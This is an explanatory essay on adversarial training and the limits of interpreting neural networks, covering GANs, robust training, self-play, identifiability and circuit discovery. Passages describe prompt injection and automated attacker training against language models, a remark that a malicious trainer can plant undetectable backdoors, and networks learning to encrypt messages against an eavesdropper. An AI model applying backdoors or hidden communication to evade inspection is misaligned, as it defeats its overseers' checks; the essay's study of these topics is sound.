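# What adversarially trained neural networks learn, and how far it can be explained

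## What adversarial training is, and in what sense its result is opaque

Adversarial training is a family of methods for training a neural network against an opponent. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and training automatically adjusts those numbers until the program does well on a set of examples. In adversarial training, the opponent supplies inputs or judgements aimed at the network's current weaknesses. The opponent can be a second network, a search algorithm, or a copy of the network itself. Engineers use these methods to build fast image and video generators, and to make image classifiers and language models harder to fool.

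The people who train a network choose the data and the goal, and they can read every number in the finished network. But they usually cannot explain, both briefly and correctly, what those numbers do together.

### A network of three neurons

A neuron in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products and passes on the total. The multipliers are the network's weights. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed once the network is in use. The total that a neuron passes on is its activation, which differs from input to input. Many networks add a rule, called ReLU, that turns any negative total into zero.

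Suppose a network has two inputs, two neurons in a middle layer that follow the ReLU rule, and one output neuron. The first middle neuron has weights 1 and −1, the second has 0.5 and 1, and the output neuron has 2 and 0.5. On the input (2, 1), the first middle neuron computes 2 − 1 = 1 and the second computes 1 + 1 = 2, so the output is 2×1 + 0.5×2 = 3.

Suppose the right answer was 2. The loss is a number that measures the error. Here it is the squared difference between the output and the right answer, which is 1. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For the four middle weights these slopes are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and for the two output weights they are 2 and 4. With a step size of 0.01, the first neuron's weights become 0.92 and −1.04, the second's 0.48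 and 0.99, and the output neuron's 1.98 and 0.46. The same input now gives 2.48, and the loss has dropped to 0.23. Training a large network repeats this step many times, over many examples and with far more weights.

### The opponents

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the opponent is a second network. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator D takes an image x and puts out a probability that x came from the real data. The two share one objective, which D's training pushes up and G's training pushes down:

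min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. If D currently gives 0.9 to a real photograph and 0.2 to a generated one, the sum is log 0.9 + log 0.8, about −0.33. In each round of training, the program first runs a batch of random inputs through G, draws an equal number of real images and adjusts D's weights to raise the sum, which tends to push the 0.9 up and the 0.2 down. Then it draws fresh random inputs, holds D's weights fixed and adjusts G's weights to lower the sum, which pushes the 0.2 up. The slopes for G are calculated backwards through D, so G's weights receive information about real images only through D's weights. Early in training, D rejects crude samples with near certainty, and the second term hardly responds to small changes in G. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore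 had G maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same resting point and a steeper slope.

At that resting point, an ideal discriminator answers 1/2 for every image because it has no evidence to separate real images from generated ones. For a fixed G, if an image has probability density a in the real data and b in G's output, D does best by maximising a log D + b log(1 − D). Setting the derivative, a/D − b/(1 − D), to zero gives D = a/(a + b), so an image three times as common in the data as in G's output should get 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted this best answer into the objective and proved that the result reaches its minimum, −log 4, exactly when G's distribution equals that of the data. Then a = b everywhere, so D = 1/2.

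The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that is optimal at every stage, but real training meets neither condition. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) lists the usual failures: the two networks never settle, the generator makes nearly the same picture whatever random numbers it gets, or the discriminator becomes so accurate that the generator's gradients vanish.

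Robust training has a different origin. For virtually any image that a network classifies correctly, as Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, explain, there is some change too small for a person to notice that makes the network give a wrong label. Random noise has to be very strong to do the same, so the weakness lies in particular directions that an attacker must look for. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the search into the objective:

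min over weights of E[max over |δ| ≤ ε of the loss at x + δ]

Here δ is the change to the input, and ε limits its size, commonly by capping how much any one pixel may change. The inner part of the formula is the attack, and the outer part is the training. The three-neuron network with its original weights illustrates both. Near the input (2, 1), its output rises by 2.25 for each unit added to the first input and falls by 1.5 for each unit added to the second, so its input gradient is (2.25, −1.5). An attacker allowed to shift each input by 0.1 therefore picks (2.1, 0.9), which raises the output from 3 to 3.375 and the loss from 1 to 1.89. Robust training then takes its gradient step at (2.1, 0.9), with the correct output still 2.

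In a large network the slopes change from place to place, so the attack takes several small steps and pulls the input back inside the limit after each one. It may still miss the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the losses it reached clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that attacks of this type rarely find anything much worse, but it doesn't rule out that much worse inputs exist.

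Self-play is the third arrangement. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves. A game-playing network plays against such a copy, and training strengthens whatever led to wins. The opponent improves because the network does. Researchers in this field don't usually call it adversarial training, but it shares the feature that matters here, an opponent that changes with the learner.

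### Where it is in use

Image and video models other than pure GANs now use adversarial objectives too. Diffusion models, the leading alternative to GANs, make a picture by removing noise over many steps, which is slow. *One-Forcing* (2026), a paper on video generation, describes how recent methods add a discriminator late to help reduce those steps to one or a few, and traces this line of work back to early video GANs.

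According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), the still-image models SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell are products of this kind of compression. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) uses it to cut an eight-step generator to two steps. Lin, Xia and colleagues generated two-second video clips at 1280×720 in real time, with a single pass through the network, in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025). *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2025) extends the method to video that a user can steer as it plays, and *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) uses a discriminator to restore picture quality in its fast "Flash" video models.

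There are many robust classifiers, but they remain mostly research products. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 on the public leaderboard RobustBench for one standard test on small images, and 30 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ImageNet, attacks may usually change each pixel value by at most 4/255, or four steps on a 256-level brightness scale. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses 17 classifiers from RobustBench, along with others trained against a three-step attack.

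The largest current use of adversarial training is probably in language models. The attacks are pieces of text, often prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that pairing an automated attacker with adversarial training is common practice in industry. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini. In *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI trained an attacker and a varied set of defenders at the same time. The attacker earned reward for valid break-ins, and the defenders earned it for resisting and finishing their task. OpenAI used the attacker in training GPT-5.6, and earlier versions of it in training every production model from GPT-5.2 on. The company calls this procedure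 self-play, so the terms "self-play" and "adversarial training" have begun to overlap.

### What the builders decide, and what nobody decides

In all these cases, the builders choose the data, the objective, the number and arrangement of neurons, the limit on the attack, and the inputs and outputs they will accept. They don't specify which features will form or assign features to particular neurons. A feature is a property of the input or output that a network represents internally, such as an edge, a tree or a topic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

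Someone can choose how a network is trained without knowing what it will learn, as an early case shows. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a network to steer a Humvee using camera images of the road and a record of his own driving. It drove well until it came to a bridge, where it swerved. *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a 2016 article in Scientific American, reports that Pomerleau found the reason after long testing in the laboratory. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to tell which way the road went. Pomerleau had chosen the camera, the routes and the objective, but he had not chosen grass as a cue.

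A network can be opaque in this sense even to its builders. Companies keep the weights of many models secret from outsiders, but the builders can print every weight, record every activation, and run the network again on the same input with one value changed. No neuroscientist has that kind of access to a brain. The builders still lack a description of the network that is both short and true. A complete printout of the weights is true, but for an image generator with two billion weights, a person reading one number a second would need 63 years to get through it. "It draws dogs" is short but doesn't explain how the network draws them.

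The three-neuron network is a small example of this problem. Before the training step, the phrase "how far the first input exceeds the second" was enough to describe what the first neuron measured. Its new weights, 0.92 and −1.04, make that description slightly wrong. On the input (1, 0.9), the first input is still larger, but the neuron's total is −0.016, so its activation is zero. Every number is still visible, but the training procedure doesn't provide a better description.

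### Why the objective is no substitute

The description cannot be read off the training objective, because the objective depends only on the network's outputs. If we double both weights of the first middle neuron and halve the output neuron's weight on it, the network gives the same answer to every possible input, so the loss is the same for both versions. This example is harmless, because the two versions differ only in how they scale the same computation, and there are theorems about how much of a network its outputs can determine. The Humvee is a worse case. On the roads where Pomerleau trained it, following the grass and following the tarmac would have produced much the same loss, but the two strategies gave different results at the bridge. Similarly, the GAN objective requires generated images to match the real ones in distribution, but has no term for edges, trees or any other intermediate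 step.

General theory does not provide the missing explanation either. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues write that, for most networks in practical use, current mathematics cannot characterise even the regions of input that receive each label.

Adversarial training makes a network harder to explain because the opponent keeps changing. In ordinary training, the target is written down as a set of images, labels and a loss. A generator's target depends on the discriminator's current weights, which nobody wrote and which will soon change. In robust training, the network learns from images that the attack altered using the network's own earlier weights. Builders could log all of this, so the difficulty here too is understanding the process, not getting access to it. But an account of why the finished network has the features it has may need to refer to a long series of opponents that no longer exist.

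Li, You and Huang (2026) report something like this in *ROAD*. They trained a one-step image generator with a single adversarial objective, using a discriminator that saw each image through a fixed random mixture of features from another, frozen network. Image quality rose quickly, then wavered and slowly declined, while the discriminator's confidence stayed high. When they swapped in a freshly drawn mixture, the discriminator's margin between real and generated images fell from about 5 to about 0. This drop is not so surprising, since a network trained on one mixture has no reason to work with another. In a more telling test, they fitted simple new classifiers to tell real images from generated ones, and these did worse with the original mixture than with a fresh one. The generator's remaining faults were disproportionately those its own discriminator was least able to detect. Drawing a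 new mixture every 5,000 steps prevented the decline. *ROAD* attributes the decline to the generator and discriminator having adapted to each other around one view of the images. If so, explaining either network on its own would leave out part of the reason for its behaviour.

Robust training may also leave more to explain. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, because the boundary between classes can be much more complicated. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point to studies in which the internal representations of robust networks seem closer to human intuition. A network can have both a more complicated boundary and more familiar features, so the effect of adversarial training on how well we can understand a network should be measured case by case.

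### Features that share space

Listing what each neuron responds to often fails to produce a short description of the network, because many neurons respond to several things with no obvious connection. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network must represent two independent properties with one number. It can store +1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is, and their sum when both are. A later ReLU layer can then read the positive part as the first property and the negative part as the second. This fails only when both are present, because the sum is then 0, the same value as when neither is. If each property occurs in one input in a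 hundred, both occur together in one in ten thousand, and the ReLU readout recovers about 99 per cent of the variation in each property. A linear readout never recovers more than half, however rare the properties are.

An investigator with perfect access can read a stored value of 0 and still be unable to tell which of two situations produced it. An investigator who tries only linear readouts may conclude that a property is barely there when a later layer could recover it almost perfectly. The arrangement is useful because most properties are absent most of the time.

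Small demonstration networks use superposition, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, treats this as settled. It is less clear how far real networks do the same. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several features are weak evidence for it, because they can arise in other ways. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features are stored at right angles, without overlap. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, each of the two neurons responds to both features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question whether superposition, together with the idea that features are directions in the space of activations, is the right frame.

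### When an explanation counts as good

An explanation of a network can look convincing and be wrong, so it needs tests. One test is whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the network actually computes. The direct way to check this is to intervene by changing an internal value and observing the output. For example, consider the claim that the first middle neuron of the small network, with its original weights, supplies most of the output on (2, 1). Setting that neuron's activation to zero lowers the output from 3 to 1, so the claim holds. For large networks, Barez and colleagues recommend also removing random parts of the same size for comparison, and running the reverse experiment, in which only the named part keeps its normal activity.

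An account that is faithful on a few examples may still fail on others, so the next test is whether it predicts new cases. Shi and colleagues reserve the highest of their six grades of claim for accounts that correctly predict the results of changes they were not fitted to. The description "measures how far the first input exceeds the second" passes this test for the original neuron on any input. For the retrained neuron, it is roughly right on (2, 1) but wrong on (1, 0.9).

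The remaining test is whether a person can use the explanation. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much more accurately people who have been shown the explanation can predict what the network will do on inputs they have not seen, compared with people who have not been shown it. The same comparison works for how well people repair the network's errors.

An explanation can pass some of these tests and fail others. The printout of two billion weights is faithful, and running those weights on a computer predicts every new case perfectly, but nobody can use the printout. A picture of what a neuron responds to may be easy to grasp but describe the computation badly. Philosophers disagree about whether a simplified model that does reasonably well on all three tests counts as an explanation, but the tests can be applied whichever view is right.

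## What mathematics says can and cannot be recovered

Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing one left the three-neuron network's answers unchanged. The same holds more generally for hidden neurons, which are those between the inputs and the output. If we multiply all the weights coming into a hidden ReLU neuron by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the network still computes the same function. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 contributes 3·ReLU(2x) to the output. Rescaling by 3 changes this to 1·ReLU(6x), which is equal for every x. Both are 6 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1. The factor must be positive because ReLU treats positive and negative totals differently.

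Swapping two hidden neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function either. Ten hidden neurons can be ordered in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) treats both rescaling and reordering as well known, and counts two sets of weights as equivalent if some combination of the two operations turns one set into the other.

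Two networks can have very different weights and still be the same for every practical purpose. An investigator should not read much into the size of a single incoming weight, since the same neuron can have an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 in one version, and weights of 6 and 1 in the other. The product of the two weights is safer to interpret, because it is 6 in both versions. These symmetries do little to hinder explanation, because anyone who knows about them can allow for them. It matters more whether the network's behaviour leaves anything else undetermined.

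### Recovering weights from behaviour

A network's weights are identifiable if its function determines them up to reordering and rescaling. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 2, bias −1 (a constant added to its total) and outgoing weight 3 gives the output 3·ReLU(2x − 1). This is zero up to x = 0.5 and then rises with slope 6. An observer who sees only outputs can locate the bend at 0.5, which gives the ratio of bias to incoming weight. The slope gives the product of the incoming and outgoing weights, but the observer cannot determine the two weights separately.

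With more inputs, the creases become surfaces, and the creases of later layers bend where they cross those of earlier ones. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) build on a method that reconstructs weights from this pattern. They prove that an open set of identifiable weights exists whenever the input layer and every hidden layer have at least two neurons. "Open" means that any small enough change to weights in the set keeps them in the set, so these weights are not isolated exceptions. The function can therefore vary in as many independent ways as there are weights and biases, minus one for each hidden neuron, whose scale is free. With biases added, the three-neuron network has nine adjustable numbers and two hidden neurons, so its function can vary in seven independent ways.

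The word "most" in the title refers to network designs. The theorem does not show that most weight settings of a given design are identifiable, or that training tends to reach identifiable ones. Unidentifiable settings are easy to construct. A neuron in a second hidden layer receives only activations that are zero or positive. If its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it never fires, so its outgoing weights could take any value. The incoming weights and bias stay negative under any small enough change, so these unidentifiable settings also fill an open set.

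Grillo and Montúfar proved that idle neurons, which an investigator could delete, are not the only source of this problem. They constructed an open set of weights for which no smaller version of the network computes the same function, yet the weights can still vary continuously without changing any output.

All this assumes exact knowledge of the function, but a real observer has only a finite number of measurements. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) investigates conditions under which finitely many samples are enough.

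These theorems matter most to an outsider who can query a network but can't see its weights, since the builders already have them. Where the weights are identifiable, a complete record of the network's behaviour contains the same information as a complete list of its weights, apart from the order of the neurons and the scale of the weights, and both are long. Identifiable weights therefore don't guarantee a unique explanation.

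### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a small part of a network said to carry out one behaviour. Here is a network with four hidden neurons and two such circuits. Its inputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "yes" when exactly one is 1. It answers "yes" if its output exceeds 0.25.

| Hidden neuron | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution on (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) |
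|---|---|---|---|
| P | ReLU(a − b) | 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Q | ReLU(b − a) | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0 |
| R | ReLU(a + b − 1) | −1 | 0, 0, 0, −1 |
| S | ReLU(a + b) | 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 |

The whole network correctly outputs 0, 1, 1, 0. P and Q alone output 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, which is also correct, and R and S alone give the same outputs. P and Q detect whether either input exceeds the other, while R and S count the ones and cancel the count if there are two. Of the sixteen possible subsets of neurons, six get every input right. Only two of these, P with Q and R with S, fail if any neuron is removed, and they share no neurons. An investigator looking for a part of the network that is sufficient by itself will probably stop at the first pair they find.

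Further intervention helps here. If we delete only R from the full network, the input (1,1) produces an output of 1 and a wrong "yes". So it is false that P and Q compute the intact network's answer while the rest is idle. More accurately, the network runs both methods and adds the results. Defenders of interpretability can fairly reply that some apparent ambiguity comes from testing too little, or from insisting on one short explanation when the network does two things. The fuller explanation is longer and takes more work to find.

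Training produces this kind of variety without anyone designing it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry an internal state forward. All 30 learned to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even with 100 per cent accuracy. To locate the computation, the researchers ran each network on one sequence, replaced the activations of a group of units with those from another sequence, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They tested every possible group. The smallest group that worked more than 90 per cent of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This is good evidence that accuracy doesn't determine which units carry out a computation, but weaker evidence that the algorithms differ, since two networks might store the same odd-or-even bit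 in the same way but spread it over different numbers of units.

An investigator can also start with a candidate algorithm and look for a place in the network that fits it. The choice of algorithm is then ambiguous too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Méloux and colleagues that many algorithms can fit the same network, and proves a much stronger one.

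### When almost any algorithm fits

Causal abstraction is a common framework for deciding whether a network implements an algorithm. The investigator writes down the algorithm and its intermediate variables, such as whether the first two items are equal. An alignment map then reversibly transforms a layer's activations into a new list of numbers and assigns some of those numbers to each variable.

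To test the match, the investigator picks a base input and a donor input, then runs both the algorithm and the network on the base input. In the algorithm, the investigator sets the variable to the value it has on the donor. In the network, the investigator sets the matching numbers to their donor values, uses the map to translate the list back into activations, and lets the network finish its computation. The score is the share of trials in which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

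Most researchers allow only linear maps, which are roughly rotations of the space of activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then every algorithm that solves the task fits every network that solves it, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
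- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to house the steps of the algorithm.

The activations then uniquely identify the input. An unrestricted map can use them to compute the value the algorithm's variable should have and, after the swap, produce activations that lead to the required answer. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation itself, using the network for little more than identifying the input.

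The experiments support this result and extend it to networks that can't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. One task was to complete a sentence in which one person gives something to another by supplying the recipient's name. The candidate algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. Among the Pythia language models, only the versions with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues could also fit the algorithm to the versions with 31 million and 70 million weights, though less accurately once those were fully trained, and perfectly to models whose weights were still random. When a network can't do the task, the fit therefore reflects the map rather than an algorithm in the network.

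Another experiment used a small network that decided whether two pairs of items had the same relation, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the algorithm's variables were accessible in the early layers and much less accessible in the third. With flexible maps, this difference between layers disappeared, so the result depended on the choice of map.

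The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a reasonable amount of data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, it scored low. They compare the map in their proof to extreme overfitting, and suggest giving more weight to maps that carry over to unfamiliar cases. That seems right, but the new cases must differ enough from the training examples to make the test hard, because their learned maps did carry over to unseen test examples in the main experiments.

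Defenders of causal abstraction can also keep the restriction to linear maps. In the 410-million-weight model, the linear map's score rose over training roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope if the map reflects the model. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps, but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so linear maps too may compute part of the answer themselves.

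*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists also commonly restrict themselves to linear maps, and that no pretrained large language model is known to realise a causal variable non-linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. The lack of examples in large models may be only weak evidence for linearity if most searches have used linear tools. Such tools can miss information, as in the earlier example of two properties stored in one number, which only a ReLU readout could recover well. Linearity is a sensible working assumption for now, but an explanation that relies on it should state it as a premise.

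### Independent factors and a generator's inputs

The random numbers that go into an image generator raise a similar problem. Ideally, each would control one thing, such as the size of a dog or the brightness of the scene. Researchers call a representation disentangled if a change in one underlying factor changes only one part of it. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can learn such a representation from arbitrary unlabelled data without built-in assumptions.

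As a special case, suppose a generator uses two independent random numbers from the standard bell curve, z₁ for size and z₂ for brightness. Let u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. This is a rotation by 45 degrees combined with a reflection, and it leaves the bell-shaped cloud of points unchanged, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second generator could take u₁ and u₂, convert them back into z₁ and z₂, and draw the same picture. In that generator, raising u₁ by 1 raises both size and brightness by about 0.71. Any given image is equally likely under both generators, so no method can tell from the images alone which pair of numbers the generator used.

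Locatello and colleagues proved that, for any set of two or more independent random numbers with a probability density, there are infinitely many reversible ways to mix the numbers so that each new one depends on all the old ones and the overall distribution stays the same. This holds whether or not the numbers follow a bell curve.

The experiments used variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it, but the theorem doesn't depend on that design. A GAN's generator also usually starts from independent random numbers, and its objective depends only on how the generated images are distributed. The objective therefore doesn't favor a generator with one number per factor over one that mixes the factors across its numbers. In the 45-degree example, the mixing needs no extra neurons because the first layer's weights can absorb it. A generator's hidden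 neurons can't be mixed as freely as its inputs. ReLU acts on each hidden neuron separately, so rotating a hidden layer would generally change the output, and only reordering and rescaling can be done without changing it.

The theorem leaves open what happens in practice, where data have structure and training may favour some solutions. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out, using six methods with six settings each, seven data sets and 50 random seeds. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without the true labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on another data set.

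In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the same researchers add that built-in assumptions about the model and the data may be enough in practice, since some models may naturally settle on the disentangled solution. They ask others to state those assumptions. A person can also find useful directions among a trained generator's inputs by changing one number and looking at how the pictures change. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the person who names the change is supplying labels.

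### What a score for each input can reveal

Feature attribution methods give each feature, or part of the input, a score for its contribution to the output. Two of the most popular, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image or an average over the training data. Both are complete, which means the scores add up to the difference between the network's output on this input and its average output on the baseline. Both are also linear, which means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

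These sound like good properties, but users often want to know something else, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan. Consider a network with a single input, a baseline of x = 0, and an applicant at x = 1. Here are three possible networks:

- The output equals x, so it is 1 at x = 1 and rising.
- The output climbs to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls steadily, passing 1 at x = 1.
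- The output climbs to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there.

With only one input, completeness forces the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is 1 for all three networks. Yet a small increase in x would raise the first network's output, lower the second's and leave the third's unchanged. The score correctly measures how the output compares with the baseline, but that doesn't answer the applicant's question.

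*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Suppose an investigator wants to tell networks that behave one way near an input from networks that behave another way, using only a feature's score. For each kind of network, take the probability of a correct verdict in the least favourable case. If the attribution method is complete and linear, the two probabilities add up to at most 1, whatever rule the investigator uses to read the scores. Tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1, because it is right half the time on each kind.

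The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the value of interest and that the baseline includes values some way from it. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include models that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough. If the network is known to be linear, the theorem doesn't apply and the scores are informative.

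A total over the least favourable networks could mislead if such networks are rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average for the family of functions axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from the bell curve. At x = 1, for a certain range of baselines, the score and the slope differ in sign between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tables and three image collections. They used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including the plain input gradient, sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method they tried was close to guessing. The failure the theorem describes therefore also appeared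 in ordinary trained networks, at least for these two questions and with single pixels as the features.

The theorem does not apply to the input gradient, because the gradient is not complete and does not depend on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient always separates sensitive from insensitive features within a small enough neighbourhood. It can still fail over larger changes, where the slope at one point is a poor guide to how the output changes.

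Their more general advice is to state the question precisely and then test it by running the network on altered inputs. One such question is whether a 5 per cent change in one feature can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output cannot change faster than the input, their formula gives a detection rate of 92 per cent after five runs, with no false alarms. For ten features varied together, a rate above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method won't work for all the pixels of a photograph at once, but it is practical for a watermark of a few pixels.

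### The cost of finding a small explanation

Even when the question is precise and an explanation exists, finding it may take too long. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is easy to check but, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no method finds solutions quickly in every case. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to explanations of single decisions, for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

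Deciding whether flipping at most k inputs can change a model's answer is easy for a single neuron, because one can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the current answer and flip the top k. The same problem is NP-complete for a ReLU network with hidden layers. It is a yes-or-no version of the attack used in robust training, so practical attacks may miss the worst case.

Another problem was to find a smallest set of inputs that determines the model's output whatever values the other inputs take. For networks this is harder still, because even checking a proposed set means considering every combination of values for the other inputs. The problem is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people often treat as the standard example of a transparent model. This suggests that Barceló and colleagues are right not to offer their measure as the definition of interpretability.

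Finding small circuits inside a network is also computationally hard. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies sufficient circuits, which are sets of neurons that reproduce the network's answer when all the others are switched off. Deciding whether a circuit of at most a given size exists is NP-complete for a single input, and harder still if the circuit has to work on every possible input. The problem remains hard even in shallow networks or when a circuit close to the smallest size would be enough.

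Trying every subset of a model's components is practical only when there are few components. *Same behavior, different mechanism* also describes an exhaustive search over 14 components of the language model GPT-2 small, which required testing 16,384 subsets. Fifty components have about 10¹⁵ subsets, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 36 years.

Investigators often delete components one at a time, making each deletion permanent only if it does little damage. This is fast, but it can leave in components that could be removed together. Suppose one neuron always adds 5 to the output and another always subtracts 5. Deleting either one alone ruins the output, so the search keeps both, although deleting the pair would change nothing.

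Adolfi and colleagues showed that a more modest goal, a quasi-minimal circuit, is easy to find. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. If neurons are deleted one at a time in any fixed order until none are left, the network works at the start and fails at the end, so some single deletion must break it. The neurons left just before that deletion form a quasi-minimal circuit. A search that halves the range at each step finds such a deletion among a million neurons in about 20 steps. However, the resulting circuit may be of little use. In the four-neuron network above, if R is deleted first, the quasi-minimal circuit is the entire network.

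These hardness results all concern the worst case. They show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast method works on every network, but they leave open whether trained networks are among the hard ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because current search methods give conflicting results and often miss smaller circuits. They still say their findings should not discourage anyone from trying. For a single input, investigators can translate the search into a standard logic problem that has good practical solvers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues another option, automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

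If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, a malicious trainer can plant behaviour in some networks so that no efficient inspection will detect it.

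## Tests of behaviour that leave the inside closed

A test of behaviour uses only a network's inputs and outputs, not its weights or activations, so anyone who can run the network can test it without understanding it. One success proves that the network can do a task, and one failure proves that it doesn't always do it. Repeated trials also give an estimate of how often it fails, but only for inputs like the ones tried.

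Adversarial training makes behavioural tests harder to interpret. The network has been trained against one opponent, so a good score against that opponent is weak evidence of how well it would do against any other.

### Learning to encrypt

In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained three small networks, called Alice, Bob and Eve, without giving them an encryption method. Alice receives a message of random bits and a random key of the same length, and outputs a ciphertext, which is a list of numbers between −1 and 1. Bob has to reproduce the message from the ciphertext and the key, while Eve has to reproduce it from the ciphertext alone.

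Suppose the message has N bits, Bob's output is wrong by b bits and Eve's by e bits. Eve's training lowers e. Alice and Bob train together to lower

b + (N/2 − e)² / (N/2)²

For a 16-bit message, the second term is 0 if Eve gets 8 bits wrong, the average result of random guessing. It is 1/16 if Eve gets 6 wrong and 1 if Eve gets none wrong. It is also 1 if Eve gets all 16 wrong, because Eve could then recover the message by flipping every bit of its answer. Squaring keeps the penalty for small leaks low, and Abadi and Andersen accepted that Eve would therefore do slightly better than chance.

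Training alternated between one batch for Alice and Bob and two for Eve, usually with 4,096 messages per batch. The extra batch gave Eve a small advantage without fitting Eve too closely to the current Alice. In one 16-bit run, Eve's error fell at first, as Alice and Bob began to communicate. It rose again from about step 10,000, and by step 15,000 Bob decoded messages almost perfectly while Eve's accuracy was close to that of guessing.

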